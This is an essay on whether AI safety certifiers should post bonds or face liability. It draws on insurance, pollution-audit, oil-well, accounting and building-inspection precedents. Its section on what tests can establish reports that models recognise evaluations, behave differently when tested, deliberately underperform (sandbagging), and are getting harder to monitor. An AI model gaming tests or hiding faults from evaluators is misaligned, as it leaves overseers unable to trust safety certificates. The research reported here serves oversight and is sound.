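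Sherlock found the cause, helped Euler write the claim and put it to a vote, which passed. Under Sherlock's rules, its own committee decided first, and a customer could appeal to a vote by holders of a separate crypto token. Sherlock had an obvious conflict of interest in judging a claim against itself, though rejecting such a clear claim would probably have driven away its customers.

The payment was quick mainly because nobody had to decide whether the auditor had been careless. The cover applied if someone stole money through a flaw in the contracts, and a careful auditor who missed the flaw would have owed the same amount. The code, the theft and the amounts were all on a public ledger, and anyone could rerun the attack to check that it worked.

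Sherlock had also bought cover for itself from Nexus Mutual, a pool whose members vote on claims. Nexus Mutual's *Euler Finance Exploit* records that the members refused Sherlock's first claim because it left out a $500,000 deductible, then approved a second for $1 million. That matches a quarter of the $4 million left after subtracting the deductible from $4.5 million. Sherlock and its investors would then have borne about $3.5 million.

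The members also approved nine claims from Euler's users, for about $2.4 million. They agreed that the policy covered this kind of theft, then checked only whether each claimant had active cover, had proved a loss and had claimed the right amount.

The thief then returned the money, and in April 2023 Euler began reimbursing its users, so some of them had now been paid twice. Nexus Mutual's terms gave it a right to such reimbursements, and eight of the nine claimants said they would repay it. The ninth, who had received 199.6 ether (Ethereum's currency), refused. Nexus Mutual had recovered 99% of what it paid out in a dollar-linked currency but only 32% of what it paid in ether, with one more repayment promised. A bond that pays within days will sometimes cover losses that later shrink, and the drafters should expect that some of the overpayment won't be recovered.

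### The pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Poor countries were supposed to get the money quickly in an outbreak. To avoid arguments, the bank tied payment to published numbers.

For a coronavirus, the conditions included at least 250 deaths in eligible countries, at least 20 of them in a second country, and continued growth in cases. At least 12 weeks also had to pass after the outbreak began. The World Health Organization declared Covid-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The numbers met the conditions on 31 March, and the firm that did the calculations confirmed this on 17 April, when about 150,000 deaths had been reported worldwide. The bonds and contracts then paid $195.84 million to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

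The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people, because too few deaths occurred in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds' conditions were so strict that money would come too late to stop an outbreak.

The bonds failed to serve their purpose even though everyone agreed on the numbers. Strict payout conditions made them cheaper to sell, and AI developers who set the conditions for their own risk bonds would have the same reason to make them strict. For example, a bond that paid out only after an AI agent had broken into 1,000 organisations would not help the patients of a single hospital group that the agent had shut down for a month.

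A count of deaths or hacked organisations also can't show that anyone made a mistake. A threshold based on such a count makes it easy to prove that a disaster was large, which is useful for compensation. But if a certifier provides the money, it is still paying for any serious incident above a minimum size, whether or not it made a mistake.

### What tests of AI systems can establish

Testers can, in principle, estimate an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If the model misbehaves on a fraction f of occasions, the chance that it behaves well in all n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. After 3,000 clean trials, a certifier can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000. A retester who then found a rate of one in 100 would have fairly convincing evidence that something was wrong with the certificate.

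This reasoning holds only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

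If only the other 4% of trials counted as evidence about real use, the certifier would have 120 clean trials instead of 3,000. It could then rule out only rates above about 2.5%, a limit 25 times weaker than the original claim. This estimate may well be too pessimistic, because a model can detect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. It may also be too optimistic, because the trials the model didn't detect as tests may have been unusual in other ways.

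Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one evaluator declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. A certifier with a bond at stake would be sensible to do the same, but a developer that needs a certificate by law would then have no way to get one.

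#### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The evidence on this is thin. Anthropic had an investigator look inside Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and a judge score whether awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge connected awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. A certifier would need to know both to tell a wrong certificate from bad luck.

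In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared six models in long tasks where the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, although one would expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved scores substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was false. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

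Sandbagging, where a model hides its faults, leads a retester to miss wrong certificates, but a model that misunderstands the test can lead a retester to contradict a correct one. The certifier would then lose its bond money because of how someone worded a prompt. The score depends so much on wording that a developer, a certifier and a claimant could each commission a competent retest and get the result they wanted.

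In AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI concluded that this was not enough to show that models would never do so in real use, because it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the results. A government institute can publish a finding with those caveats, but a certificate with them would be hard to prove wrong, so it would be a weak basis for a bond.

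#### Better access and real use

Giving evaluators deeper access to the model would help. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests without access to a model's internals are increasingly unreliable for behaviour such as deception, and that evaluators need that access. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit, but the 96% figure supports its argument. According to work cited in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, researchers can sometimes also alter a model's internal activity so that it acts less as if it were being tested. A court would then have to decide whether the altered model was still the one the certifier had approved.

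Developers can also monitor models in real use, where there is no test to recognise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits, in which people deliberately look for failures. But monitoring may be getting harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

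### Which triggers still work

If the certifier has to pay after any serious incident, evaluation awareness doesn't matter, because payment doesn't depend on a test. But the certifier is then providing accident insurance, and pays for bad luck as well as mistakes.

A retest still works for some claims about what a system *can* do. If a model was certified as unable to write working attack software and a retester gets it to write some, the certificate was wrong, whether or not the model detected the test. One example is enough, so the error is about as easy to check as a mis-issued web certificate. A failed attempt proves much less, since the model may have deliberately underperformed. For claims about what a system *would* do, a retest is a poor trigger for payment, whether the system passes or fails, until someone can measure how much detecting a test changes its behavior.

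Claims about small, frequent failures are the one kind of safety claim for which ordinary statistics, applied to measurements from real use, can separate a wrong certificate from bad luck within weeks. Suppose a certifier states that an agent exceeds its permissions at most once in 10,000 tasks. If that is right, a million tasks should produce at most about 100 failures. If there are 140, chance is a very unlikely explanation, provided the failures are independent. One customer with a broken configuration could cause 50 of them, so somebody has to examine the individual failures. The developer also holds the logs, and nobody knows how well small failures predict catastrophes.

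Proven breach of procedure holds up best as a basis for a claim, because the evidence concerns what the certifier did rather than how the model behaved. An inspector can read the certifier's records to see whether it ran the required tests, checked for sandbagging, and reported how often the model recognised that it was being tested.

#### Bonding a procedure

A certificate of procedure is much easier to bond than a certificate of safety. A certifier that does the work can be nearly sure of keeping its money, and a surety can check a sample of its files. The bond can also be far smaller than the earlier $50 million, which a careless certifier would lose only after a harmful mistake and a successful claim. If skipping work saves $500,000 and an inspector has a 50% chance of catching it directly, a bond of $1 million per audit is enough to offset the saving. If the chance is only 10%, the bond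 would have to be $5 million, which a certifier with $10 million could still post for one audit at a time.

The drawback is that few people want a certificate of procedure. DigiNotar had passed outside audits, and TÜV had checked only PIP's procedures. Readers would probably read an AI certificate of procedure as a promise of safety.

A bond on procedure could also make the audits worse. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods, change the scope when something looks suspicious, and keep developers from gaming their criteria. A certifier that loses money whenever it departs from a written list will stick to the list, and a developer that knows the list can prepare for it. The drafters could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum set of tests and letting the certifier add others, but the bond would give the certifier no reason to add any.

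#### Bonding checkable facts

Some claims about a developer fall between a claim about procedure and a claim that the system is safe. They matter for safety, and a single counterexample can disprove them. Examples are that the model on sale is the one the certifier tested, that the developer ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size, and that a certain safeguard was switched on in every product. A log, a bill for computing power or a former employee could show that such a claim was false, and bad luck would then be a weak defence.

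A certifier would have to pay on such a bond even if the developer had deceived it. This seems fair if the audit was deep enough to expose the deception. A sensible AAL-1 certifier would refuse to bond these facts, and customers would learn from the refusal. Paying a reward to whoever proves the statement false, as in IKP, would give insiders a reason to come forward. The law would have to keep the reward well below what the developer could lose, or employees might be tempted to arrange the violation themselves.

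None of this helps victims when the facts were true, the certifier followed the procedure, and the system still did harm. In the invented example, the bond would not pay out for such an honest error, and the shortfall would still be $450 million.

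## Does money at stake make certifiers more careful or drive them out?

People who want certifiers to post bonds or face lawsuits expect a firm that can lose money to check more carefully, while those who want to shield certifiers expect it to refuse risky clients, write defensive reports or leave the business. Both could be right, since the same rule might improve one firm and bankrupt another. There isn't enough evidence from AI certification to settle the argument yet, because no AI certifier seems to have forfeited a bond or lost a lawsuit over a certificate. But researchers have studied what happened when the stakes changed for pollution auditors, oil producers and accountants, and private building certifiers in three countries have lost some or all of their insurance.

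### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as an AI developer normally chooses and pays its own. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement.

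The regulator could already strike off an auditor that filed false reports and void its reports for other clients, but hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

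The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a small profit. Plants under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average.
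3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, half of them within ten days of the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat checks earned more. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the more accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

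Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants under the old rules, whose auditors weren't expecting it. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for fine dust from boiler chimneys, but the repeat checks found 59% over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Many of the reported figures were just below the limit, so they looked plausible and attracted little attention.

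False reports of compliance fell by about 80% under the new rules. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the drop didn't come simply from attracting better auditors.

The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. For a common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, which is larger than the legal limit of 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part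 of the average difference. With the most extreme readings capped, the reduction is between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

#### Who pays and how much the auditor can lose

The experiment is better evidence about who should hire, pay and check a certifier than about how much a certifier should stand to lose, because no auditor posted a bond or faced a new kind of lawsuit. In the first year, auditors earned the same whether or not their reports were accurate, yet those under the new rules already reported much more pollution than the others. They may have worried about losing future work, but nobody had threatened them with a specific penalty.

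When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported rose by a further 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that having money at stake also helped, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't assign accuracy pay at random. The difference between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees (about $350) per audit.

Auditors under the old rules kept filing false reports even though they could in theory lose their whole business. As the earlier bond formula predicts, the threat of a large loss did little to deter them when the chance of getting caught was close to zero.

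Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the four changes had the largest effect, and they think the changes depend on one another. Without repeat checks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still invented the readings. Auditors known to be lenient would still have attracted more clients if there had been repeat checks but no random assignment.

Accuracy pay is much better than a bond for a small certifier, because the certifier would risk part of its fee instead of money it doesn't have. If the average fee for an AI audit were $2 million and pay varied in the same proportions as in Gujarat, the most accurate certifiers would earn about $780,000 more per audit than the least accurate. That is more than the $500,000 that careful work cost in the earlier example. The scheme also didn't drive auditors out in Gujarat, where more volunteered each year than the researchers needed, probably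 because the pay was good.

The scheme is hard to copy mainly because the colleges could measure the same chimney again, whereas a second test of an AI model's behaviour may prove little. Paying certifiers for accuracy would work better for checkable facts, such as how much computing power a developer used. The scheme also needs enough certifiers to compare. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, but ranking three AI certifiers would mostly measure luck.

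Assigning a new certifier every year would also be wasteful if it took months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in trades where this is a problem, such as financial audit. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently making numbers up. If AI certifiers are mostly honest but their methods are weak, changing how they are paid will improve their certificates less than it improved Gujarat's audits.

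### Oil producers in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it. If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well can become an "orphan" left to the state. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring all operators to post a bond or similar security. The amounts were modest, such as $25,000 for an operator with up to ten wells. Each firm had to comply when it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003.

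Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this change to study what happens when firms can escape less of their liability through bankruptcy. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of firms that already had bonds with the output of firms that didn't yet need them.

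The table gives the share of firms that left the industry in the year before the rule took effect, the year it was phased in and the year after. It comes from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"* and covers firms that were already producing before 1997. Each year starts in March.

| Firms by size | 2001 | 2002 (rule phased in) | 2003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
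| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

After allowing for oil prices and other trends, Boomhower estimates that the rule caused an extra 5% to 7% of firms to leave. The effect was much larger for the smallest firms and almost zero for the largest. The smallest 80% of firms also cut their production by about 5%.

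The environmental results were good. Firms that left the industry orphaned a total of about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well uncontrolled, fell by 69% per active drilling rig. That figure is less certain than the others because blowouts are rare and it is a simple before-and-after comparison. The estimated fall is 51% when neighbouring Louisiana, which didn't change its rules at the time, is used as a comparison.

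Some of the improvement in Texas came from firms taking more care, and some came from the bond driving careless firms out. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left altogether and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules. In the year of the change, 12.8% of the most productive sites run by the smallest 60% of firms passed to another operator, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years.

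#### Which certifiers would leave

The Texas bond applied to the companies that could do the damage, so it is better evidence for bonding AI developers than for bonding certifiers. In Texas, the small firms also tended to be the worse ones. That may not be true of AI certifiers, because a small specialist firm could easily have better testers than a large accounting firm. A surety that looked mainly at balance sheets would then drive out the better firms. A surety's own costs can also raise the price of a bond well above the losses it expects to pay, which shuts out some firms that would otherwise make a profit.

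Liability can also push risky work towards firms with little to lose. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells tended to pass to smaller firms, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were five percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar wells that hadn't been sold. Small firms may buy old wells partly because they can run them more cheaply, but the sellers also escape the cost of plugging them. Texas now has a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026), so the bonds didn't solve the problem permanently.

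Something similar could happen with AI if wealthy certifiers worried about lawsuits left risky developers to certifiers with almost no assets.

### Accountants under heavier liability

Accounting researchers have studied liability by comparing audit firms with different legal forms. In an ordinary partnership, a large judgment can cost every partner their savings and home. In a limited liability partnership (LLP), the firm's money and the negligent partner's personal wealth are still at risk, but the other partners' is safe. In a limited company, even the negligent partner's personal wealth is usually safe.

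It is hard to observe whether an audit was right, so these studies use indirect signs of quality. One is how often auditors issue a "modified" opinion, which includes a qualification or warning. Another is the size of unusual accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands. Managers can use them to make the accounts look better, and a careful auditor should limit this.

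#### Britain and Japan

British audit firms have been able to become limited liability partnerships since 2001. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, compared 38 firms that switched with firms that kept unlimited liability. They found no sign that audits got worse after a switch on three measures of quality. The firms that switched didn't lose market share or have to lower their fees, which suggests that clients saw no decline either.

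Audit firms took on more listed companies, which are riskier clients, after they switched. This supports one argument for a liability shield, that firms facing smaller losses will accept work they would otherwise refuse.

However, the change in liability was fairly small. Lennox and Li give the example of a firm with $50 million that loses a $150 million lawsuit. In an ordinary partnership, the partners could have to pay the other $100 million from their personal wealth. In an LLP, the firm still loses its $50 million and the negligent partner's personal wealth is still at risk, but the other partners' personal wealth is protected. In theory, this could raise or lower quality, because partners have less reason to check each other's work but more reason to be careful with their own.

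Japan allowed the same switch in 2008. Japanese companies publish how many accountants worked on their audit, so Chi and Pan (2021), in *Legal liability, audit manpower allocation and audit quality*, could look at effort as well as results. After a firm became an LLP, fewer partners signed each audit, but more licensed accountants worked on it. Fees rose, and the usual measures of audit quality didn't change.

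Chi and Pan point out that the switch increased the risk for partners who signed, because they could no longer rely on their colleagues' personal wealth to help pay a judgment. Some partners responded by declining audits. Heavier personal liability therefore seems to have led, in a mild form, to both more work and more refusals, as the two sides would predict.

#### China

Studies of China have found larger effects. *Auditors' organizational form, legal liability, and reporting conservatism* (Firth, Mo and Wong, 2011) examined 5,007 audits of listed companies from 2000 to 2004. Audit partnerships with unlimited liability were more likely than limited-liability audit firms to issue modified opinions, mainly warnings that a struggling client might not survive. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010), a conference paper on the same period, reports that fraud was more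 likely among clients of the limited-liability firms. But the unlimited partnerships audited only 10% to 15% of listed companies. Cautious accountants may also have preferred to work in them, and dishonest clients may have avoided them.

A later reform gives better evidence. From 2010, China required audit firms that were limited companies to become LLPs, which removed the limit on what a negligent auditor could lose. *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behavior* (He, Pan and Tian, 2017) found that auditors were more likely to issue modified opinions afterwards. *Does the transformation of accounting firms' organizational form improve audit quality?* (Wang and Dou, 2015) found that the firms' clients had smaller unusual accruals. Because the switch was compulsory, these results are less likely to reflect careful firms choosing to take on more liability.

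#### Why the results differ

The results may conflict less than they seem. The British and Japanese reforms protected a negligent auditor's colleagues from liability, while the Chinese reform exposed the negligent auditor to it. If auditors respond mostly to what they could lose through their own mistakes, audits should improve clearly in China and change little in Britain and Japan. For AI, this would be a reason to put some of the lead assessor's own pay at risk, as well as the firm's money.

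Lennox and Li suggest another explanation, which is that liability matters less in countries such as Britain because other institutions keep audits honest there. AI certification has few such institutions so far, so in that respect it is closer to China in 2010 than to Britain in 2001.

The extra warnings in China could also be defensive. An auditor afraid of lawsuits may protect itself by warning that a company could fail, and a count of warnings doesn't separate defensive warnings from honest ones. The smaller accruals suggest that at least some of the improvement was real, but none of these studies could repeat the measurements, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

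None of them compared liability with immunity either. The British LLPs could still lose all the money in the firm, whereas a certifier with the FRONTIER Act's immunity would usually owe victims of a catastrophe nothing. The British results therefore don't show that complete immunity is harmless. Several American studies examined a 1995 law that reduced auditors' liability, but Lennox and Li object that these studies had no unaffected firms for comparison, and that the major firms had become LLPs at about the same time.

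There is better evidence that very large claims can destroy audit firms. Lennox and Li cite a 2006 estimate that an award of €200 million to €400 million could bring down one of Britain's four biggest audit firms, and that €30 million to €40 million could bring down a smaller one. Open claims against Britain's six largest audit firms rose from three in 1983 to 627 in 1993. Insurers could no longer use past claims to predict future ones, and auditors found it harder to get insurance.

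### Building certifiers who lost their insurance

New Zealand, Australia and England let private firms take over building inspections that councils used to do. The builder or owner typically hired the firm to check the plans and the work, and the law required the firm to have professional insurance.

Such insurance normally covers claims made during the policy year, even if the inspector made the mistake years earlier. If an insurer adds an exclusion at renewal, the certifier therefore loses cover for its old certificates as well as its new ones.

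#### New Zealand

New Zealand allowed private building certifiers from the early 1990s. Over the next decade, builders put up many houses whose cladding let in water and whose untreated timber frames rotted. In 2009, the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion.

As claims increased, insurers excluded leaks from private certifiers' policies, and the regulator restricted what the certifiers could approve. The Building Act 2004 then replaced them with accredited authorities, which in practice were nearly all councils. The councils had approved many leaky houses too, so the problem can't have been only that builders paid the private certifiers. Many inspectors had accepted building methods that almost everyone thought adequate.

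With many builders and certifiers gone, owners sued councils, often the only defendants left with money. In 2011, the government offered to pay a quarter of repair costs, and participating councils would pay another quarter if they had approved the house. If a private certifier had approved it, the owner generally got only the government's quarter and had to pay three-quarters of the cost instead of half.

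#### Australia

In November 2014, a cigarette on a balcony started a fire that spread up the combustible cladding of the Lacrosse apartment building in Melbourne. In 2019, a tribunal awarded the owners an initial A$5.7 million. It held the private building surveyor who had approved the design responsible for 33% (about A$1.9 million), the fire engineer for 39% and the architect for 25%.

Insurers were worried about cladding after the Grenfell Tower fire in London killed 72 people in 2017. By the middle of 2019, Australian certifiers could hardly find a policy that didn't exclude cladding. Several states required cover without that exclusion, so certifiers stood to lose their licences, and much construction would have stopped. New South Wales, Victoria and Queensland changed their rules to accept policies with exclusions. Some certifiers still left the profession or stopped taking on tall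 buildings.

Much of the cost fell on the public and the owners. Victoria set up a A$600 million programme to replace dangerous cladding and funded half of it through a levy on building permits. New South Wales offered owners interest-free loans.

#### England

English private inspectors had the same trouble with insurers after the Grenfell Tower fire. Aedis, one of the larger firms, stopped work in 2019 when it couldn't get the insurance it needed, and councils had to take over its unfinished projects. The government accepted policies with fire safety exclusions, and the Building Safety Act 2022 later removed the requirement for private inspectors to have government-approved insurance. Developers of tall residential buildings can no longer choose their inspector, and a public regulator does that work.

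Insurance wouldn't have helped many flat owners anyway, because the Court of Appeal held in the 2019 Herons Court case that a private inspector didn't owe them the legal duty builders and designers have to build homes properly. The government committed £5.1 billion to replacing unsafe cladding and planned to recover some of the money from the industry. Many developers agreed to repair their own buildings.

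#### Why the insurance requirement failed

In all three countries, one kind of defect affected many certified buildings. Insurers can cope with occasional unrelated mistakes but not with one mistake repeated thousands of times. AI certifiers face the same risk because AI products can share an underlying model, and some insurers are already excluding AI from their coverage.

These cases show that certifiers can lose their insurance and leave, as supporters of a shield expect. They also show that compulsory insurance doesn't guarantee careful inspections, since insured inspectors approved many of the defective buildings. Australia and England relaxed their insurance rules just when people most needed the cover. Legislators who require bonds for AI certifiers should expect similar pressure to relax the requirement if sureties refuse to issue the bonds.

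### When there are only a few certifiers

Probably few firms can assess frontier models, though nobody seems to have published a reliable count. If there are only three and one leaves, the other two may not have enough staff to take on its clients. Texas had thousands of oil operators who could take over the wells of those that left. The risk of driving firms out therefore deserves more weight in frontier AI certification than it did in Texas oil.

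Even when there are few certifiers, not every kind of stake is likely to drive them out. Certifiers can raise their fees to pay for a bond if developers must have a certificate and few firms can provide one, whereas small oil producers couldn't raise the price of oil to pay for theirs. The price of a bond is therefore unlikely to drive certifiers out as long as somebody will sell them one. They are more likely to leave if they can't get cover at any price, or if one mistake could bankrupt them.

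This favours small, certain penalties over huge, unlikely ones. A certifier with ten clients and accuracy pay modelled on Gujarat's would have about $7.8 million at stake each year without raising any of it in advance. It could also post the small bond on procedure described earlier, at least for one or two audits at a time. Neither the accuracy pay nor the bond would do much to compensate victims.

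Governments could also do some of the assessing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looked at nine American auditing systems in high-risk industries, including aircraft, medical software and nuclear power. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing when the possible harm to outsiders was large, the information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry, conditions that fit frontier AI well.

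Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the tests that matter most for safety, particularly those that need deep access to a model. Private firms could do most of the rest, including audits of governance and security, under public oversight. A large jurisdiction such as the US might need hundreds of public staff. The nine cases show what governments do, but they don't show that it works best. A public tester can make the same mistakes as a private one, as New Zealand's councils did, but an insurer's refusal to renew its policy wouldn't force it to close.

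Stein and colleagues also suggest a pool of private auditors, with firms appointed to audits according to their expertise. If a regulator made the appointments, this would copy a central part of the Gujarat experiment. It could work with far fewer than 34 firms, because even with three, a developer could no longer dismiss a certifier for being too strict.

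## Is bond money there when needed, and is it enough?

Small but likely penalties can make a certifier careful without giving victims much money. Supporters of bonds also promise compensation. For decades, other industries have relied on bonds and guarantees to provide it. Builders and land registries have mostly paid what was promised, but coal companies, oil companies and the financial firms that guaranteed mortgage securities have a much worse record.

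### Federal construction

The bonds that the Miller Act requires from contractors on larger US federal projects are probably the best example of bonds that work. According to PolicyRisk, an insurance reference site, the performance bond normally equals the full contract price. If the contractor defaults, the surety can finish the work itself, arrange for another contractor to finish it, or pay the government's extra costs up to the bond amount.

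The bond is usually much larger than the loss. Suppose a builder abandons a $20 million courthouse after the government has paid it $8 million, and finishing the job costs $15 million. The government can put the unpaid $12 million of the price toward that, so the surety pays only $3 million, or 15% of the $20 million bond.

A separate payment bond protects subcontractors and suppliers. They know who they are and what the contractor owes them, and they can prove it with invoices. The Act gives them a year after their last work or delivery to sue, as a GSA brochure on the law explains. (The GSA manages federal buildings.)

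Sureties pay out a small share of the premiums they collect. Across all kinds of surety bonds, American sureties' losses were 20.5% of premiums in the first nine months of 2025, down from 24.9% a year earlier, according to Risk & Insurance's *Surety Insurers Hit Record Profits, But Federal Infrastructure Boom Nears End*. Their net profit margin in 2024 was 45.6%. On a building project, the owner usually pays for the bond, because contractors add the premium to their price. The low payouts don't necessarily make this a bad deal for the owner, because sureties also turn away contractors they don't trust. The State of Nevada describes the premium as mainly a fee for that vetting.

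The vetting seems to be worth paying for. Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, studied US government contracts from 2005 to 2015, using variation in the contract size above which bonds were compulsory. Bonds reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%, saving about 4% of the federal construction budget after premiums. There is only suggestive evidence that sureties achieved this by choosing and monitoring contractors. EY's *The economic value of surety bonds* (2025) also reports benefits, such as lower prices from contractors, but the surety industry commissioned it and it relies partly on a survey of owners' opinions.

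For small contractors that can't get a bond on their own, the US Small Business Administration promises to repay the surety 80% or 90% of its losses. From 2006 to 2018 the agency charged the surety 26% of the premium and the contractor $7.29 for every $1,000 of the contract, and these fees covered the programme's costs, according to 2M Research's *SBA Surety Bond Evaluation* (2020).

A government could do the same for small certifiers. A 90% guarantee would cut the surety's potential loss on the earlier $50 million bond from $40 million to $4 million. The surety might then be willing to write the bond, but it would also have much less reason to read the certifier's audits.

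### Land registries

In many countries, the state keeps a register of who owns each piece of land and compensates people for losses caused by errors in the register. A typical victim is a homeowner whose signature a fraudster forged to sell the house.

In England and Wales, the land registry compensates people who lose money because of an error in the register, and they don't have to prove that the registry was careless. It can then try to recover the money from the forger or from a careless lawyer. The register covers more than 26 million titles, and the registry has usually paid out well under £20 million a year, a small part of its fee income of around £300 million. Most American homeowners instead rely on private title insurers, whose claims typically come to about 5% of premiums or less.

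Losses from errors in the land register are easy to cover because they are small and mostly unrelated. A forged signature in Leeds doesn't make one in Cardiff more likely, and one mistake can't cost much more than the property is worth. Ownership can also be checked, so disputes about whether the register was wrong rarely last for years.

A guarantee like this can still fail if too little money backs it. California had a similar system from 1914, with a fund built from users' fees. In 1937, a single court judgment exceeded the whole fund, and the state later abolished the system.

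### Coal mines

Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to restore the land they mine and to post a bond that would cover the cost if they don't. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that regulators held about $10.2 billion of these guarantees in 2017. Surety bonds made up 76%, collateral such as cash 12%, and companies' own promises to pay 12%.

GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018) is a rare source on how often bonds are large enough. Coal companies forfeited more than 450 bonds between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cleanup in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and regulators hadn't yet determined the cost in the other 26%. The bond was therefore enough in about 70% of the cases where the cost was known. GAO didn't collect data on how large the shortfalls were.

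Mine bonds fell short partly because they left out the cost of treating water pollution. Regulators may not approve a mine that they expect to pollute water for the long term, so the original bond never includes that cost. An AI certifier's bond could easily have the same gap, because a certifier approves a system only if it thinks serious harm is unlikely. If legislators base the size of the bond on the certifier's own risk estimate, they will leave out the harm that a wrong certificate lets through.

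Regulators can ask for more money later, but a failing company may not have it. Utah's regulator reviewed one mine in 2014 and asked for another $195,000 on top of a $445,000 bond. The company had stopped mining there in 2012 and gone bankrupt in 2013, and it never paid. (The regulator expected the original bond to be enough anyway.)

Surety bonds are also poorly suited to obligations with no end date, such as treating polluted water for decades. Pennsylvania and West Virginia have set up trust funds for water treatment instead. A developer that publishes a model's weights creates a similar problem, because nobody can recall the copies. A surety would probably refuse to guarantee a certificate for such a model indefinitely, so a trust that grows over time might work better.

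#### Companies that guaranteed themselves

Some states let a financially strong coal company "self-bond" by promising to pay for the cleanup from its own funds. It could qualify with, for example, an A credit rating or a net worth of at least $10 million, but its self-bonds couldn't exceed a quarter of its US net worth.

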